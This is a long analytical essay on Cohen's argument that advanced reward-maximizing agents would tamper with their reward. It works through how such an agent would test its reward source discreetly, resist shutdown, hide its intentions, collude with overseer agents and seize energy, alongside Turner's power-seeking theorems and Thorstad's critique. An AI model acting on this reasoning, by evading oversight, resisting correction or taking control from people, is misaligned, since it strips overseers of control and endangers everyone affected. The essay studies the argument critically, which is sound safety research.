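Cohen defends the first assumption with tasks that nobody could do well without forming hypotheses. One is treating a depressed patient. A human therapist considers what might be causing the depression and what might relieve it, and an agent could hardly do better than the therapist without doing this at least as well. Another is playing a series of unfamiliar video games, each 50 times before moving to the next. To score highly, the agent has to spend the first few rounds of each game guessing what earns points and testing its guesses, then use what it has learned in the remaining rounds.

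The step from the game to the camera relies on a comparison with people. According to the University of Oxford, Cohen calls it the key insight that an advanced agent has to work out how its rewards depend on its actions, and that if people can think of a possible answer, we should expect the agent to think of it too. We can think of the proximal model quite easily. Cohen accepts that an agent could do some narrow tasks well without such reasoning. The video games show only that the agent must look for causes of reward inside a game, but it would be odd for an agent that understands computers well to consider only those causes.

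A critic has replied that thinking of a hypothesis is different from acting on it. A monk may know that narcotics would feel more rewarding than meditation, yet refuse them because he doesn't want to become someone who cares about narcotics. Cohen answers that his assumption, which he wishes he had worded more clearly, concerns what the agent *will* do, and that the agent's surroundings include whatever produces its rewards. He also thinks the agent's deeper motives don't matter here. If Edward Snowden tried to enter the White House, we could predict his arrest without knowing why he went. Similarly, if an agent is trying to maximize reward, we can work out the consequences without knowing why.

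That answer is reasonable for an agent that pursues reward, but it doesn't fully address the monk's case, because the monk isn't pursuing the reward that narcotics would give him. Other critics told Cohen that an agent could learn a new game as people do, by starting with some idea of what counts as success and revising it. He replied that if the score measures success, looking for the causes of success is the same behavior as looking for the causes of reward. The agent would also have learned that this method works in unfamiliar settings, so it should at least consider using it elsewhere. Cohen's low credence of 10% depends on his being right in a larger dispute about whether training produces agents that pursue reward.

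### Would it plan what to find out?

The second assumption is that an advanced agent understands the value of information. In the interview, Cohen says that if one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than another and the agent cares about only its next five rewards, it shouldn't give up any of them to run a test. But it should run one if the two hypotheses are about equally plausible, a test would sacrifice little reward, and the agent will be acting for a long time. Cohen expects this of an advanced agent because it's hard to be extremely competent in the world while being irrational about which facts to learn.

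Cohen says that designers could build this reasoning in explicitly, or a training process could search through many policies and find one that has it. In a neural network, part of the computation from observation to action would then have to test hypotheses.

One interviewer asks Cohen whether the second assumption needs stating, since rational testing seems to follow from good hypotheses. Cohen says it does, because he has designed a theoretical agent that doesn't satisfy it. The agent considers many models of the world and judges each plan by the worst of the plausible ones. It would avoid an unfamiliar experiment if even one plausible model predicted a bad outcome, however much it stood to learn.

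Cohen doubts that developers would build such an agent by accident, although he sees one way it could happen. Developers often penalize a system for straying too far from a model that imitates people, and people rarely run experiments on the source of their own reward. An agent penalized this way might never hold up the sheet of paper. He expects the penalty to become much less useful once agents outperform people, because it holds them close to human behavior. This prediction about what developers will want seems less secure than his claim about what a rational planner would do. His own figures are consistent with that, since his largest credence in any of the four failures is 40% for two-fifths of agents.

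### How strongly could it favour the distal model?

The argument requires only that the agent find the proximal model plausible, not likely. Cohen and Hutter write in The Decoder that an agent should consider both the proximal and the distal model plausible unless it has "strong innate convictions" about minor details of the world. The third assumption is that an advanced agent probably won't have such a built-in preference, or inductive bias, for the distal model.

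AIXI halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit needed to write it down, so we can measure in bits how large the bias would have to be. If the proximal model takes about 7 bits more than the distal one, AIXI gives it a little under 1% of their combined weight. With the numbers used above and a horizon of 10,000 rewards, testing is worthwhile if p is greater than 1/4000, which corresponds to a difference of about 12 bits. A probability of one in a billion corresponds to about 30 bits.

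Doubling the horizon offsets only one more bit of bias, so a long horizon does little to counter a strong bias. The chess program in the table would need a horizon of more than 2.5 billion rewards before the test became worthwhile. If designers could make the distal model sufficiently simpler than all its rivals, even an agent with a very long horizon would leave the camera alone.

Cohen agrees that a chess program would probably have such a bias. If the program has only ever observed chess positions, "the world is a chessboard, and winning brings reward" is a short hypothesis. The proximal model is longer because it has to describe a planet, a computer on it that simulates chess games, and a memory cell that records who won. The program has never needed any of these to explain what it observes, so it would assume that the distal model was true and play chess.

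An agent that works in the real world needs a detailed model of computers, cameras and people for its ordinary work. Once it has that model, it needs to add little to represent the reward as depending on what the camera records. Cohen also expects developers to give many advanced agents a ready-made model of the world, which would include all of this from the start.

One objection is that artificial worlds can be useful. Cohen mentions AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaTensor, which searches for faster ways to multiply matrices. If most valuable problems could be reduced to problems like these, agents might never need to model the room where their rewards come from. Cohen replies that people had to notice that solving these small problems would be valuable. An advanced agent could find such problems better than we could, so people with goals in the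 real world would have little reason to confine it to an artificial one.

Cohen also argues that dismissing a reasonable hypothesis without evidence is dogmatic, and that dogmatism makes an agent less capable in general. He gives the example of a video game in which the goal is to reach a star that has always been at the right-hand edge of the screen. A player might have learned to reach the star or merely to go right. When the star moves to the left, a sensible agent tries the more plausible goal and changes course if no reward comes. An agent that had become certain of either goal before it could tell them apart would do worse at unfamiliar tasks. He notes that in some experiments of this kind, the agent no longer receives rewards once the star moves, so it cannot correct itself.

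This is a reason to doubt that a broadly capable agent would develop a strong bias towards the distal model by accident. It is less persuasive against a bias that designers instil on purpose. An agent that was dogmatic about this one matter would do its ordinary work just as well, since both models predict the same rewards there. It would miss only the rewards it could get by interfering with the apparatus, which its designers would be happy for it to miss. But nobody knows how to instil such a bias in an agent that also understands how cameras work.

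### Could the designers mark some rewards as false?

One of the interviewers suggests that the designers could hold sheets of paper in front of the camera during training and tell the agent that the resulting rewards don't count. The agent would then have examples in which the camera and the box disagree, and the designers would have told it which one matters.

Cohen asks how the designers would tell the agent that a reward is wrong. Suppose they press a button that sends it a signal meaning "this reward is wrong". The distal model stays as it was. The old proximal model fails, but it can be replaced by one in which the reward equals the number that the camera sees *as long as nobody has pressed the button*. This new model fits every example as well as the distal model does. Its predictions for when the button has been pressed don't matter, because the agent then receives no valid reward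 to check them against. If the designers instead say that the true reward is anything except the number shown, the proximal model can predict a reward of 0 whenever the button has been pressed and still fit.

The agent has therefore learned about a button, but it now faces a new form of its old uncertainty, because the designers' correction was also a message that reached it through a physical channel it might control.

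Cohen sees some promise in the idea because the new proximal model is slightly longer than the old one. Enough such additions might make the proximal model so complicated that the agent would never take it seriously, and he would like researchers to investigate this possibility. In terms of the earlier calculation, each addition would have to add bits to the proximal model but none to the distal one.

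But additions like this may not complicate every proximal model. One such model is that the reward equals whatever value the computer finally records as valid. The computer records that value after taking the button into account, so the model already covers the button, and would cover ten more buttons without becoming any longer. The designers would have made the camera model more complicated and left the agent with a simpler, more proximal one.

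### How cheap can a test be?

Cohen's fourth assumption is that the agent can run a test in which it would lose little under either model. The sheet of paper seems to meet this condition. If the distal model is correct, covering the box for a moment does the world almost no harm, and the agent loses a little time. If the proximal model is correct, the agent can write a 1 on the paper and lose nothing.

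Cohen defends the assumption that the agent can run a test without giving up much. He points out that denying it means claiming that no such test exists anywhere in a huge range of possible actions. He thinks anyone who makes that claim about a very advanced agent should have to show it for the setting in question. The people who set up the agent's surroundings would need to have foreseen and blocked every such test that a more capable mind could devise.

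The assumption can still fail. A chess program can only choose among perhaps twenty moves, and it's hard to see how any sequence of moves would reveal whether its rewards come from people or a memory cell. With a short horizon, a test also takes up a larger share of the time the agent cares about. Cohen has acknowledged that an agent can't run the test if it knows it will receive no more rewards, because the two models then make the same predictions about everything it could observe. He treats the cost of a nonexistent test as infinite, which technically makes this a failure of the fourth assumption, but concedes that a separate assumption would have been clearer. He doubts that many developers would give up continued learning without a good reason, because he expects it to make agents much more capable.

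There is a more awkward cost in the case of ordinary agents, which is that someone may be watching. Cohen says elsewhere in the interview that people would shut an agent down if it did anything that looked bad before it had taken control. Holding a sheet of paper over the magic box would surely look bad. Suppose the test carries a probability d of permanent shutdown. The agent then risks losing its honest rewards as well, and testing pays only if, roughly,

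p · N · (1 − r̄) > c + d · N · r̄.

In the first row of the earlier table, the expected gain was 40. If there is a 1% chance of shutdown, the expected loss is 1 + 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.6 = 61, and the agent should leave the box alone. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss falls to 7 and the test is worthwhile again. The gain and the loss now both grow with N, so a longer horizon can't make up for a risky test, and the decision depends on whether the agent can test discreetly.

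A capable agent may well be able to test the two models without being detected. It might not even have to do anything, because accidents can also separate them. Suppose the shop's owner means to type 6, types 9 by mistake, and tells the agent the next morning. The agent received a 9 on an evening when she was only moderately satisfied, which counts in favour of a model based on the keyboard or the memory. One slip could be noise in a distal model that is broadly correct, but years of slips would show which model predicts the reward when the two disagree. Cohen's claim that both models fit the past equally well holds only if no such slips have happened. The risk of detection is therefore a serious objection to the scenario in which an agent waves paper in front of a camera, but a weaker objection to the conclusion that it would eventually learn how its reward works.

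### Goals learned from other evidence

Cohen and Hutter say that the agent's behavior in the magic-box example generalizes to any reinforcement learner that can intervene in its own feedback. Cohen extends the argument to agents that treat any observation as evidence about their goal, whether or not anyone calls it a reward.

A game-playing agent might learn to watch the score at the bottom of the screen. It could test whether its reward depends on anything else. Even if it were certain that only the score matters, it would still have two models of the score: a distal one about playing the game well, and a proximal one about what appears on the part of the screen that it reads. An assistant might likewise learn to try to get its user to say things like "perfect, that's great". Its distal model would be about a pleased user, and its proximal model would be about the sound that reaches the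 microphone. In each case the agent has to keep observing the evidence to keep learning what to do, and something physical has to deliver that evidence.

In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent watches what people do, infers what they were trying to achieve, and pursues that, without receiving any reward. Suppose a machine records a person's actions and sends them to the agent. On the distal model, the person acted to bring about certain good things and avoid certain harms. But the person's actions also reliably caused records of human-like actions to enter the machine. An agent that inferred that the person was trying to produce those records would try to secure the machine and keep such records coming in.

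That interpretation sounds perverse, and Cohen allows that an agent may be more likely to dismiss the proximal model in inverse reinforcement learning than in the case of reward. People usually act for reasons unrelated to being recorded, and an agent that understands people well would know this. The third assumption is therefore more doubtful for inverse reinforcement learning.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, a 2020 conference paper, suggests another possible limit. It describes "uninfluenceable" learning processes, in which what the agent learns about its goal depends on facts that its actions cannot change. Learning this way resembles ordinary Bayesian updating, and the agent would have no reason to corrupt the evidence, because doing so could not give it an easier goal. But Bayesian updating only weighs the hypotheses an agent starts with by how well they predict what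 it sees. If one of them is that the goal was always to have certain signals arrive, the agent could reach that conclusion without manipulating anything.

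## Why would an agent in control of its reward still remove threats and gather resources?

An agent that holds a card reading 1 in front of its camera gets the maximum reward. Many people would expect the agent to have nothing left to gain and so to do nothing except hold up the card, which would make it useless to its owner but not dangerous.

Cohen rejects this picture because the agent also counts future rewards, and people who notice the card can take it away or switch the agent off. Like Ring and Orseau's agent with the delusion box, the agent can still think clearly, and it plans to prevent anything from interrupting the reward. In the University of Oxford's example of a photograph glued to the camera, the agent might eliminate any real person who could remove the photograph.

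In the shop example, a contented agent would collect far less reward than an honest one. Suppose the agent overwrites the stored number with a 10 every evening and does nothing else. Each evening there is a 5% chance that the owner finds out and shuts it down for good. The agent can expect about 20 evenings of 10s, or 200 in total, whereas honest work at an average of 7 would bring 70,000 over 10,000 evenings. Tampering beats honest work over that period only if the agent gets the nightly risk of shutdown below about 1 in 13,000.

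An agent that tampers with its reward but takes no precautions is a poor planner, because it risks losing future reward. Ring and Orseau's mortal agent guards its code for much the same reason. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warned that an agent with an easy way to get high reward "won't be inclined to stop", which matters most for agents that operate over long timescales.

Even if people posed no threat, the agent's rewards would stop if the computer failed. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that the computer will need electricity and replacement parts for as long as the agent wants rewards. The agent might seek control over much of human society and the economy to secure both.

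Two recent papers separate the motive to control people from the motive to take their resources. According to *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026), some agents could do better by their own objective just by influencing the oversight and feedback they receive, which gives them a reason for conflict even if they want nothing else that people own. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly argues that an agent would treat the people who set and enforce its goal as another part of its environment to shape. Both papers build on earlier theory about reward tampering, so they aren't independent evidence for it. But the distinction is useful because there is a stronger case that an agent would seize control than that it would also take everything else.

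### Could the agent take over, and would it win?

Cohen thinks the best way to protect the reward would be to take over the world, if that is possible. His fifth assumption is that an agent with a rich enough set of actions could probably do so. More generally, he assumes that such an agent can probably achieve something if we can't conceive of a theoretical argument that rules it out. His sixth assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable one at any game it is possible to win.

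The argument depends on both the fifth and sixth assumptions. Even the best chess player in the world can't win with only a king, because a lone king can never give checkmate. In chess terms, the fifth assumption is that the agent has enough pieces to win, and the sixth is that it will play them well enough.

| Assumption | Cohen's optimistic credence that it fails |
|---|---|
| 5. A takeover is possible for an agent with a rich set of actions | 15% for at least 10% of agents |
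| 6. A sufficiently advanced agent wins if winning is possible | 5% for at least 1% of agents |

The principle behind the fifth assumption is hard to accept as it stands. No theorem rules out one person persuading every member of a parliament to resign on the same afternoon, but that is improbable. The assumption is more plausible for an agent that can send messages, write programs and hire people, because it could try many different plans and only one has to work. But any plan must succeed despite people's efforts to stop it, and people start out in control of the power stations, the armies and the off switch. Cohen makes an exception for an agent sealed in a room with its operator, where physical barriers might allow a theoretical argument that it can't interfere.

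In the Hear This Idea interview, a host objects that large groups of people, which are a bit like advanced agents, have tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen agrees that it is very hard. He doesn't expect human-level AI to succeed, except by helping to create something more advanced.

The sixth assumption is safer, partly because it is close to a definition. Cohen calls an agent "sufficiently advanced" if it could take over the world if it tried, and he says the assumption amounts to the claim that such an agent is a coherent idea. Anyone who doubts that an agent will ever outplay humanity therefore has to doubt that anyone will build one this advanced. In the interview, Cohen says it is plausible, though not particularly likely, that building one will take another 80 years.

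If a takeover is impossible or too risky, a reward maximizer should keep doing honest work, for the same reason the weak shop agent did. The reasoning therefore still holds despite this objection, but it may apply to far fewer agents. The objection also doesn't settle when an agent of moderate ability would attempt a takeover.

### How much protection is enough?

The host suggests a more modest strategy, in which the agent seals off its surroundings, holds up its pieces of paper and doesn't let anyone stop it. Cohen asks what would happen if a comet came. He supposes that the agent could raise its chance of getting maximal reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. In other words, it could cut the chance of failure from one in a million to one in ten million. The gain is

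(1 − 10⁻⁷) − (1 − 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁶ − 10⁻⁷ = 9 × 10⁻⁷,

or less than a millionth of the total. But the total is a million years of full reward. If failure would cost the agent all of it, the improvement is worth 0.9 years, or about 330 evenings at the maximum. The agent gives up nothing in return, because the card in front of its camera reads 1 all the while it is building the comet defence. If it ranks plans only by expected reward, it has to rank the plan with the defence above an otherwise identical plan without it.

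Cutting the risk by another factor of ten is worth about 33 evenings, and doing so again is worth about 3. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero. This is why Cohen expects the agent and people to compete for energy. The agent can always use more of it to protect its reward a little better, while people need some of it to grow food, so this could go badly even if the agent doesn't dislike anyone.

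Cohen remarks that people intuitively feel that spending energy is bad, but that it's unclear how to build this into an agent. To show what would change if somebody managed it, the table compares two projects using invented numbers. Securing the apparatus against people takes a year and removes a 50% chance of losing all later rewards. The comet defence takes ten years and removes a 9 × 10⁻⁷ chance of the same loss. The maximum reward is 1 per evening.

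| How the agent judges plans | Secure the apparatus against people? | Build the comet defence? |
|---|---|---|
| Counts a million years of rewards equally, at no cost | Yes, worth about 180 million rewards | Yes, worth about 330 |
| Multiplies the value of rewards by 0.999 for each evening of delay | Yes, worth about 350 | Yes, worth about 0.00002 |
| Counts only the next five rewards | No reason to | No reason to |
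| Loses 1,000 rewards for the energy used by either project, with no discounting | Yes | No |
| Accepts any plan expected to bring 99% of the maximum | Yes, since it expects only about 50% without it | Not needed |

Discounting makes the comet defence nearly worthless, but the agent still gains slightly from building it if doing so loses no other reward. Almost any loss of reward would be enough to put the agent off. With a strict cut-off instead of discounting, a project that finishes after the last reward the agent counts is worth exactly nothing to it. Cohen accepts that a sufficiently myopic agent shouldn't behave as he describes.

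A penalty for using energy works in the table, but in practice a meter would have to measure the energy and deduct the penalty, and the agent could do to the meter what it did to the camera. An agent that seeks only a satisfactory level of reward doesn't need the comet defence, but it has no reason to avoid building it either. If the first acceptable plan it finds includes an enormous fortress, it will carry out that plan.

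On these numbers, modest changes to the agent would remove its motive to build a comet defence, but only the very short horizon would remove its motive to stop people from interfering. The prediction that people would lose control therefore requires much weaker assumptions than the prediction that they would have no energy left to grow food.

### Couldn't the agent just edit a memory cell?

The host also asks why an agent clever enough to build a comet defence wouldn't just change its own code. Changing its code looks far easier than taking over the world, so the agent might do that first and stop there.

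Cohen's answer depends on what the agent believes about its reward. If it believes that reward equals the number the camera sees, it would rate a plan to change its code poorly, because the change wouldn't affect that number. If it believes that reward equals the value in a certain memory cell, setting the cell to its maximum would help, but the agent would still expect people to shut it down the next day. To get lasting reward, it would also have to prevent anyone from overwriting the cell, turning off the computer or running a different program. Cohen says that no model of the world predicts nearly maximal reward from the edit alone.

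Making the edit first and taking over later wouldn't help the agent either. If the edit has effects that people can recognize, they will respond before the agent is ready. Otherwise, Cohen thinks the edit makes little strategic difference. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* likewise predicts that the agent will hide its intentions until it has a workable plan.

The hosts propose two other solutions, in which the agent alters its own memory or beliefs. It might erase its memory of evenings without reward, or make itself believe the distal model again, so that it went back to caring about the number on the magic box. Cohen replies that no model consistent with the agent's past would predict more reward from forgetting. Restoring the distal model would mean discarding a hypothesis that the evidence supports, and the agent could lose all the reward it would otherwise get by controlling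 the camera.

One of Cohen's replies seems to conflict with the rest of his argument. He says that once an agent is almost certain of maximal reward for ever, unprecedented actions, such as breaking apart the computer it runs on, become less attractive because they might go wrong. But seizing the world's energy supply would be unprecedented too. The comet defence removes a risk of 9 × 10⁻⁷, so the agent should not build it if doing so carries a one-in-a-million chance of wrecking the apparatus.

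The agent therefore stops expanding its defenses when the next addition would create more danger than it removes. We can't tell from the argument whether that happens before or after people run short of energy. The agent has less reason to hold back from acting against people, because leaving them free to interfere is also a risk, and probably a much larger one than a comet.

### Would several agents keep one another in check?

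Having other agents watch an advanced agent might not stop it from taking over. Cohen first considers overseers somewhat more capable than people but less capable than the agent they watch. If they are reward maximizers too, they would also seize control of their rewards if they could. The most advanced agent can offer to run a program that creates a helper agent, which will take over the world and give all of them maximal reward forever. Cohen sees no reason for the overseers to refuse, since they would only have to keep quiet. Adding further layers of overseers doesn't help, because the same offer would appeal to every layer.

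The game theory here is more complicated than Cohen says. An overseer that receives an average reward of 7 for honest work should accept the promise of a permanent 10 only if it thinks the chance of receiving it is above 70%. The stronger agent would need little energy to keep the promise, since it would only have to set the overseer's reward to the maximum. But once it is in power, the overseers can no longer punish it for breaking its word. Their owner could also make the offer less tempting by rewarding them well for reporting it.

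Cohen also seems too quick to dismiss agents that aren't much more advanced than people as strategically irrelevant. Thousands of them could read logs all day, which would make it much harder for the shop agent to get the nightly risk of discovery below the 1 in 13,000 it needed.

Cohen then considers two agents of similar ability, neither of which can overpower the other. They have little reason to fight, because both can receive the maximum reward at once and a single comet defence protects both. He expects them to cooperate with each other and exclude people.

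One of the hosts suggests giving one agent the goal of thwarting another. Cohen compares this to two people shooting basketballs from opposite sides of the court while everyone else hopes the balls will collide above the basket every time. Sooner or later, one player will slip or pull a muscle. If the agents act mainly by advising people, the first to convince people that the other means them harm gains a huge advantage. Even if the balance had a 99% chance of holding each year, independently of other years, it would have only about a 37% chance of lasting a century.

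This is a good reason not to rely on rivalry alone. The argument about overseers is weaker because it assumes they are all long-term reward maximizers. If the owner chose overseers with short horizons, a promise of permanent reward would mean very little to them.

### Does catastrophe follow from the six assumptions?

When Cohen published his credences, one commenter accepted that advanced agents might interfere with their rewards but couldn't see how catastrophe followed without further assumptions. The complaint is fair. The first four assumptions lead to an agent that wants to control its reward, and the last two say that it would win a contest with people. They don't say that there has to be a contest, or that people would lose everything in it. For that, several other things have to be true:

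- The agent counts rewards over a long period and doesn't pay for the energy it uses.
- More energy always buys some extra security, and getting it doesn't create a bigger risk than it removes.
- The apparatus can keep running without people.
- No peaceful arrangement would protect the reward as well as a takeover.

Cohen argues for the first of these in discussing long horizons and the cost of energy, and he uses the comet to argue for the second. The third may not hold initially, since people currently run the power stations and make the replacement parts. An agent that depends on people has a reason to keep them alive and working, but not to leave them in charge.

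The fourth is the most open to dispute. Suppose the owner offers the agent a 10 every evening if it leaves her alone, and the agent thinks she is 99% likely to keep her word. A takeover is then better only if its chance of success is above 99%. An extremely capable agent might well be that confident, but with such an offer people could make the decision much closer than it was when honest work earned a 7.

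### Is power useful for almost any goal?

One of the hosts wonders whether the difference between the distal and proximal models matters, since any agent might want to stop people from interfering with its plans. Cohen agrees that an agent convinced of the distal model might also seek power. In the magic-box example, it might do so to make the world go well, which by assumption would be good. But suppose reward comes from a person who types in how satisfied she is. Unlike an agent that cares only about the typed number, an agent that cares about her actual satisfaction has a reason not to take over the world, because she might not be satisfied if it did.

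The wider claim that power helps with most goals is known as instrumental convergence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some instrumental values raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, examines attempts to prove claims like this. He distinguishes the claim that power would help agents from the claim that they will seek it, and from the much stronger claim that they will seek enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

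The best-known theorems come from Alex Turner and colleagues in 2021. (Turner is also the researcher who disputes that trained networks pursue reward.) They model the world as a Markov decision process in which each state carries a reward. In Thorstad's restatement, the power of a state s is

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now. E averages over the possible reward functions, weighted by their probability. Subtracting R(s) excludes the immediate reward for being in s, and the fraction at the front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. A state thus has more power if an agent that starts there can do well under many different reward functions.

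Turner and colleagues compare states by the futures they leave open. Suppose the futures available from one state include a copy of all those available from another, perhaps with the states relabelled. They prove that the first state then has at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. They also prove that when two actions lead to separate regions, the one that leaves more options open in this sense tends to be optimal.

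Shutdown does badly by this standard because it is usually a single state that the agent can never leave. Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a room with nine other states and stay in whichever it likes. Suppose also that the ten states are randomly assigned ten different rewards, and that rewards collected on the way don't count. Shutdown then has the highest reward only one time in ten, and the agent enters the room the rest of the time. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that agents with long horizons would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

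Thorstad's main objection is that a preference for keeping options open is much weaker than a tendency to disempower humanity. He also objects to counting reward functions as if nobody had chosen them. For example, most rearrangements of the true moral values would tell an agent not to help an old lady, but that hardly shows that a decent agent would mug her.

He illustrates the problem by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland has 20 states and the room still has nine, a state in Dreamland has the highest reward in 20 out of 29 cases. By the reasoning that predicted resistance to shutdown, most agents would choose to enter Dreamland. If a sensible agent would instead treat Dreamland much like shutdown, we can infer little about what it will do from the number of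 states. If it would prefer Dreamland, designers could easily make it harmless by giving it access to Dreamland.

This criticism barely weakens the argument about lasting reward, which doesn't depend on counting reward functions. A reward maximizer would avoid shutdown, even if shutdown consisted of a thousand states, because its rewards would stop. It would enter Dreamland if it expected to receive the maximum reward there forever. But people outside could still cut off the power, so it would want to secure the building first.

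An older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015), which Thorstad also discusses, is closer to Cohen's contest for energy. It divides the universe into regions and gives each a weight for how much the agent cares about it. In a simple version, every region consists of bits. The agent can get a unit of energy by scrambling a 1 anywhere, or spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

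Suppose the agent cares only about the region that contains its reward apparatus, which has five 0s, while people live in a region with eight 1s. The agent will scramble five of their 1s to fill its own region. After that, it has no reason to take the other three or to spare them. This model supports the idea that an agent will strip a region it doesn't care about, but only while it has a use for more energy. Cohen's comet example is an argument that the agent will always have such a use.

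Thorstad finds the result plausible but unsurprising, since he too destroys things he cares little about, such as the coffee beans he grinds every morning. He adds that human designers would naturally give the human region a large weight. But designers can't simply do that for the agent in Cohen's argument. They can express how much people matter only through rewards, and the agent has concluded that those rewards depend on the apparatus.

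Thorstad also thinks that some of the threats in these models have fairly simple fixes, such as limiting the agent's utility or making it averse to risk. Neither fix is straightforward here. The reward already has a maximum of 1 per evening, and the agent still wants to protect it. A limit on total reward would help only with dangers that come after the agent has reached that limit. Risk aversion could discourage an agent from gambling on taking power, but an agent already in control has no more reward to gain and could lose what it has, so it might value the comet defence even more. Thorstad also suggests scaling down the value of any action that people would probably judge catastrophic. That would help if the agent's estimate of their judgement stayed accurate and the agent couldn't raise its score by corrupting the estimate.

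Thorstad's remaining objections apply differently to Cohen's argument. He complains that the theorems describe agents without moral motives, and that they use simple forms of reinforcement learning to model minds capable of overpowering humanity. A reward maximizer lacks moral motives by definition. It may understand that a takeover would be wrong, but that knowledge doesn't change how much reward it expects. Thorstad notes, though, that a trained system can come to optimize something other than the function its training rewarded. A system trained with rewards might therefore have other concerns that would stop it from disempowering people, just as Thorstad's own concerns stop him from robbing the bank.

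## What does the argument predict for agents that fall short of the ideal?

No computer can run AIXI, and Cohen and colleagues call the subject of their analysis "a formal idealized agent". Real agents have limited computing power, misread evidence, change their plans from one day to the next, and run on machines inside the world they are trying to affect. These shortcomings weaken some steps of the argument more than others.

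Nobody can build an ideal agent, but that doesn't refute a theory about one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) informally surveys what happens to theories of rational action when the agent is part of its environment. It notes that theorists often study programs too slow to run because they help explain the ones people do run. But it also argues that an embedded agent has to solve problems AIXI doesn't face, so we can't treat real agents simply as rough copies of AIXI.

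### Limited computing power

AIXI works out everything that follows from every hypothesis it considers, which theorists call logical omniscience. A real agent can have a correct model of the world and still miss most of what the model implies. The shop agent might know exactly how the computer's memory works and how the owner's number gets into it, yet never find a way to overwrite the number.

Falling short of the ideal does more to delay the predicted outcome than to weaken the case for it. The agent needs only a plan for controlling its reward that earns more reward than doing its task as intended, not the best possible plan. Cohen's first assumption requires only that the agent form hypotheses as well as people do. If it misses such a plan today, it may find one with a faster computer or a longer search.

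Limited computation can also cause the opposite error. Cohen thinks an agent with no reason to gain power might seek it anyway because training produced a poor policy. He expects such failures to become rarer as agents improve.

### Mistaken beliefs

Bayesian updating works best when the truth is among the hypotheses the agent starts with. An agent smaller than its world can't store an exact model of that world, so all its hypotheses will be at least slightly wrong. According to *Embedded Agency*, the agent's probabilities may then swing back and forth forever, and it may fail to identify causes. These failures would matter because the agent has to find out whether its reward depends on the magic box or on the camera.

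A Bayesian agent still has some protection against giving a good hypothesis too little initial weight. Over its whole life, its predictions are at most −log₂ w bits worse than those of any one of its hypotheses, where w is that hypothesis's initial weight. If the proximal model starts with a weight of 1/1024, the agent's predictions are at most 10 bits worse than that model's. But this bound covers only the rewards the agent receives, so an agent that never interferes with the camera may stay wrong about what interference would do.

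The conclusion therefore holds for an agent that experiments, since even with a crude model it can notice that its reward depends on the camera, not the box, when the two disagree. The conclusion is weaker for an agent that never sees them disagree.

### Plans that change from day to day

Suppose the shop agent always counts the next 50 evenings equally, and honest work earns 0.6 per evening out of a maximum of 1. It could overwrite its score with the maximum for 40 evenings before the owner noticed and shut it down. Over the 50 evenings, tampering from tonight would earn 40 and honest work would earn 30. But working honestly for 10 evenings and then tampering for 40 would earn more than either, 6 + 40 = 46. Tomorrow the 50-evening window will move forward and the same plan will look best again, so the agent may put off tampering forever.

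An agent that foresaw its own delays would realize it was choosing between tonight and never, and it would start tonight. An agent that discounts by a constant factor γ avoids the problem, because the plan that looks best tonight still looks best tomorrow.

*Embedded Agency* predicts that such conflicts will be common, since agents that can't update as ideal Bayesians "tend to get into wars with their future selves". Errors can also build up when an agent can modify itself. Everitt and colleagues had shown that this ability is harmless for a perfectly rational agent that judges the future by its present aims. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, found that an imperfect agent's performance may deteriorate exponentially, and that an agent with the right goals may gradually lose them. The imperfections they studied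 included a wrong model of the environment and a wrong discount factor. The same process could presumably weaken an agent's pursuit of reward, though whatever replaced it wouldn't necessarily be safer.

Inconsistent planning most weakens the last two steps of the argument, because an agent can't secure its apparatus against people unless it sticks to a plan. But Cohen thinks many developers will want agents that plan over the long term, and they would treat this inconsistency as a fault to fix.

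Even a deliberately short horizon may not stay short. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen imagines an agent that counts only the next hour's rewards, with a clock marking the end of the hour. If the agent could break the clock before then, it could extend the period it cares about. Whether the horizon is safe would then depend on how long it takes to break a clock, which is probably much less time than it takes to take over the world.

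### An agent inside its world

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating him. AIXI likewise assumes that nothing in its environment can overwrite its policy, so it has no reason to guard its program. A real agent that understands it runs on a computer does have a reason, so part of the argument applies more strongly to it.

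The theory is much less tidy without the boundary, though. Wyeth and Hutter study a version of AIXI that predicts its actions and observations together, as one sequence. They prove that even in about the simplest world possible, where each reward copies the agent's last action, there are sequences of actions for which the agent's predictions never settle on the right answer. This is a worst case, and they don't know whether the agent would ever choose those actions. With a standard adjustment to its probabilities, the agent does learn to predict any deterministic environment.

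*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI's hypotheses also exclude any world containing a second AIXI, because AIXI considers only environments that are, in a technical sense, easier to compute than itself. The theory of AIXI therefore can't support Cohen's prediction that two equally advanced agents would cooperate. A variant, reflective AIXI, can reason about agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of it, but it still needs unlimited computing power, and they don't know how it would treat improvements to itself.

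In principle, a stranger failure could stop an agent from tampering at all. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill by searching for proofs about what each choice would bring. Given long enough, it finds a proof that taking the $10 would bring it nothing, so it takes the $5. The proof is valid because the agent never takes the $10, and in logic anything follows from a false premise. A reward maximizer might reject tampering because of a similar proof. But the same error could just as easily stop it from ordering stock, and developers would have to fix the error before the agent was much use.

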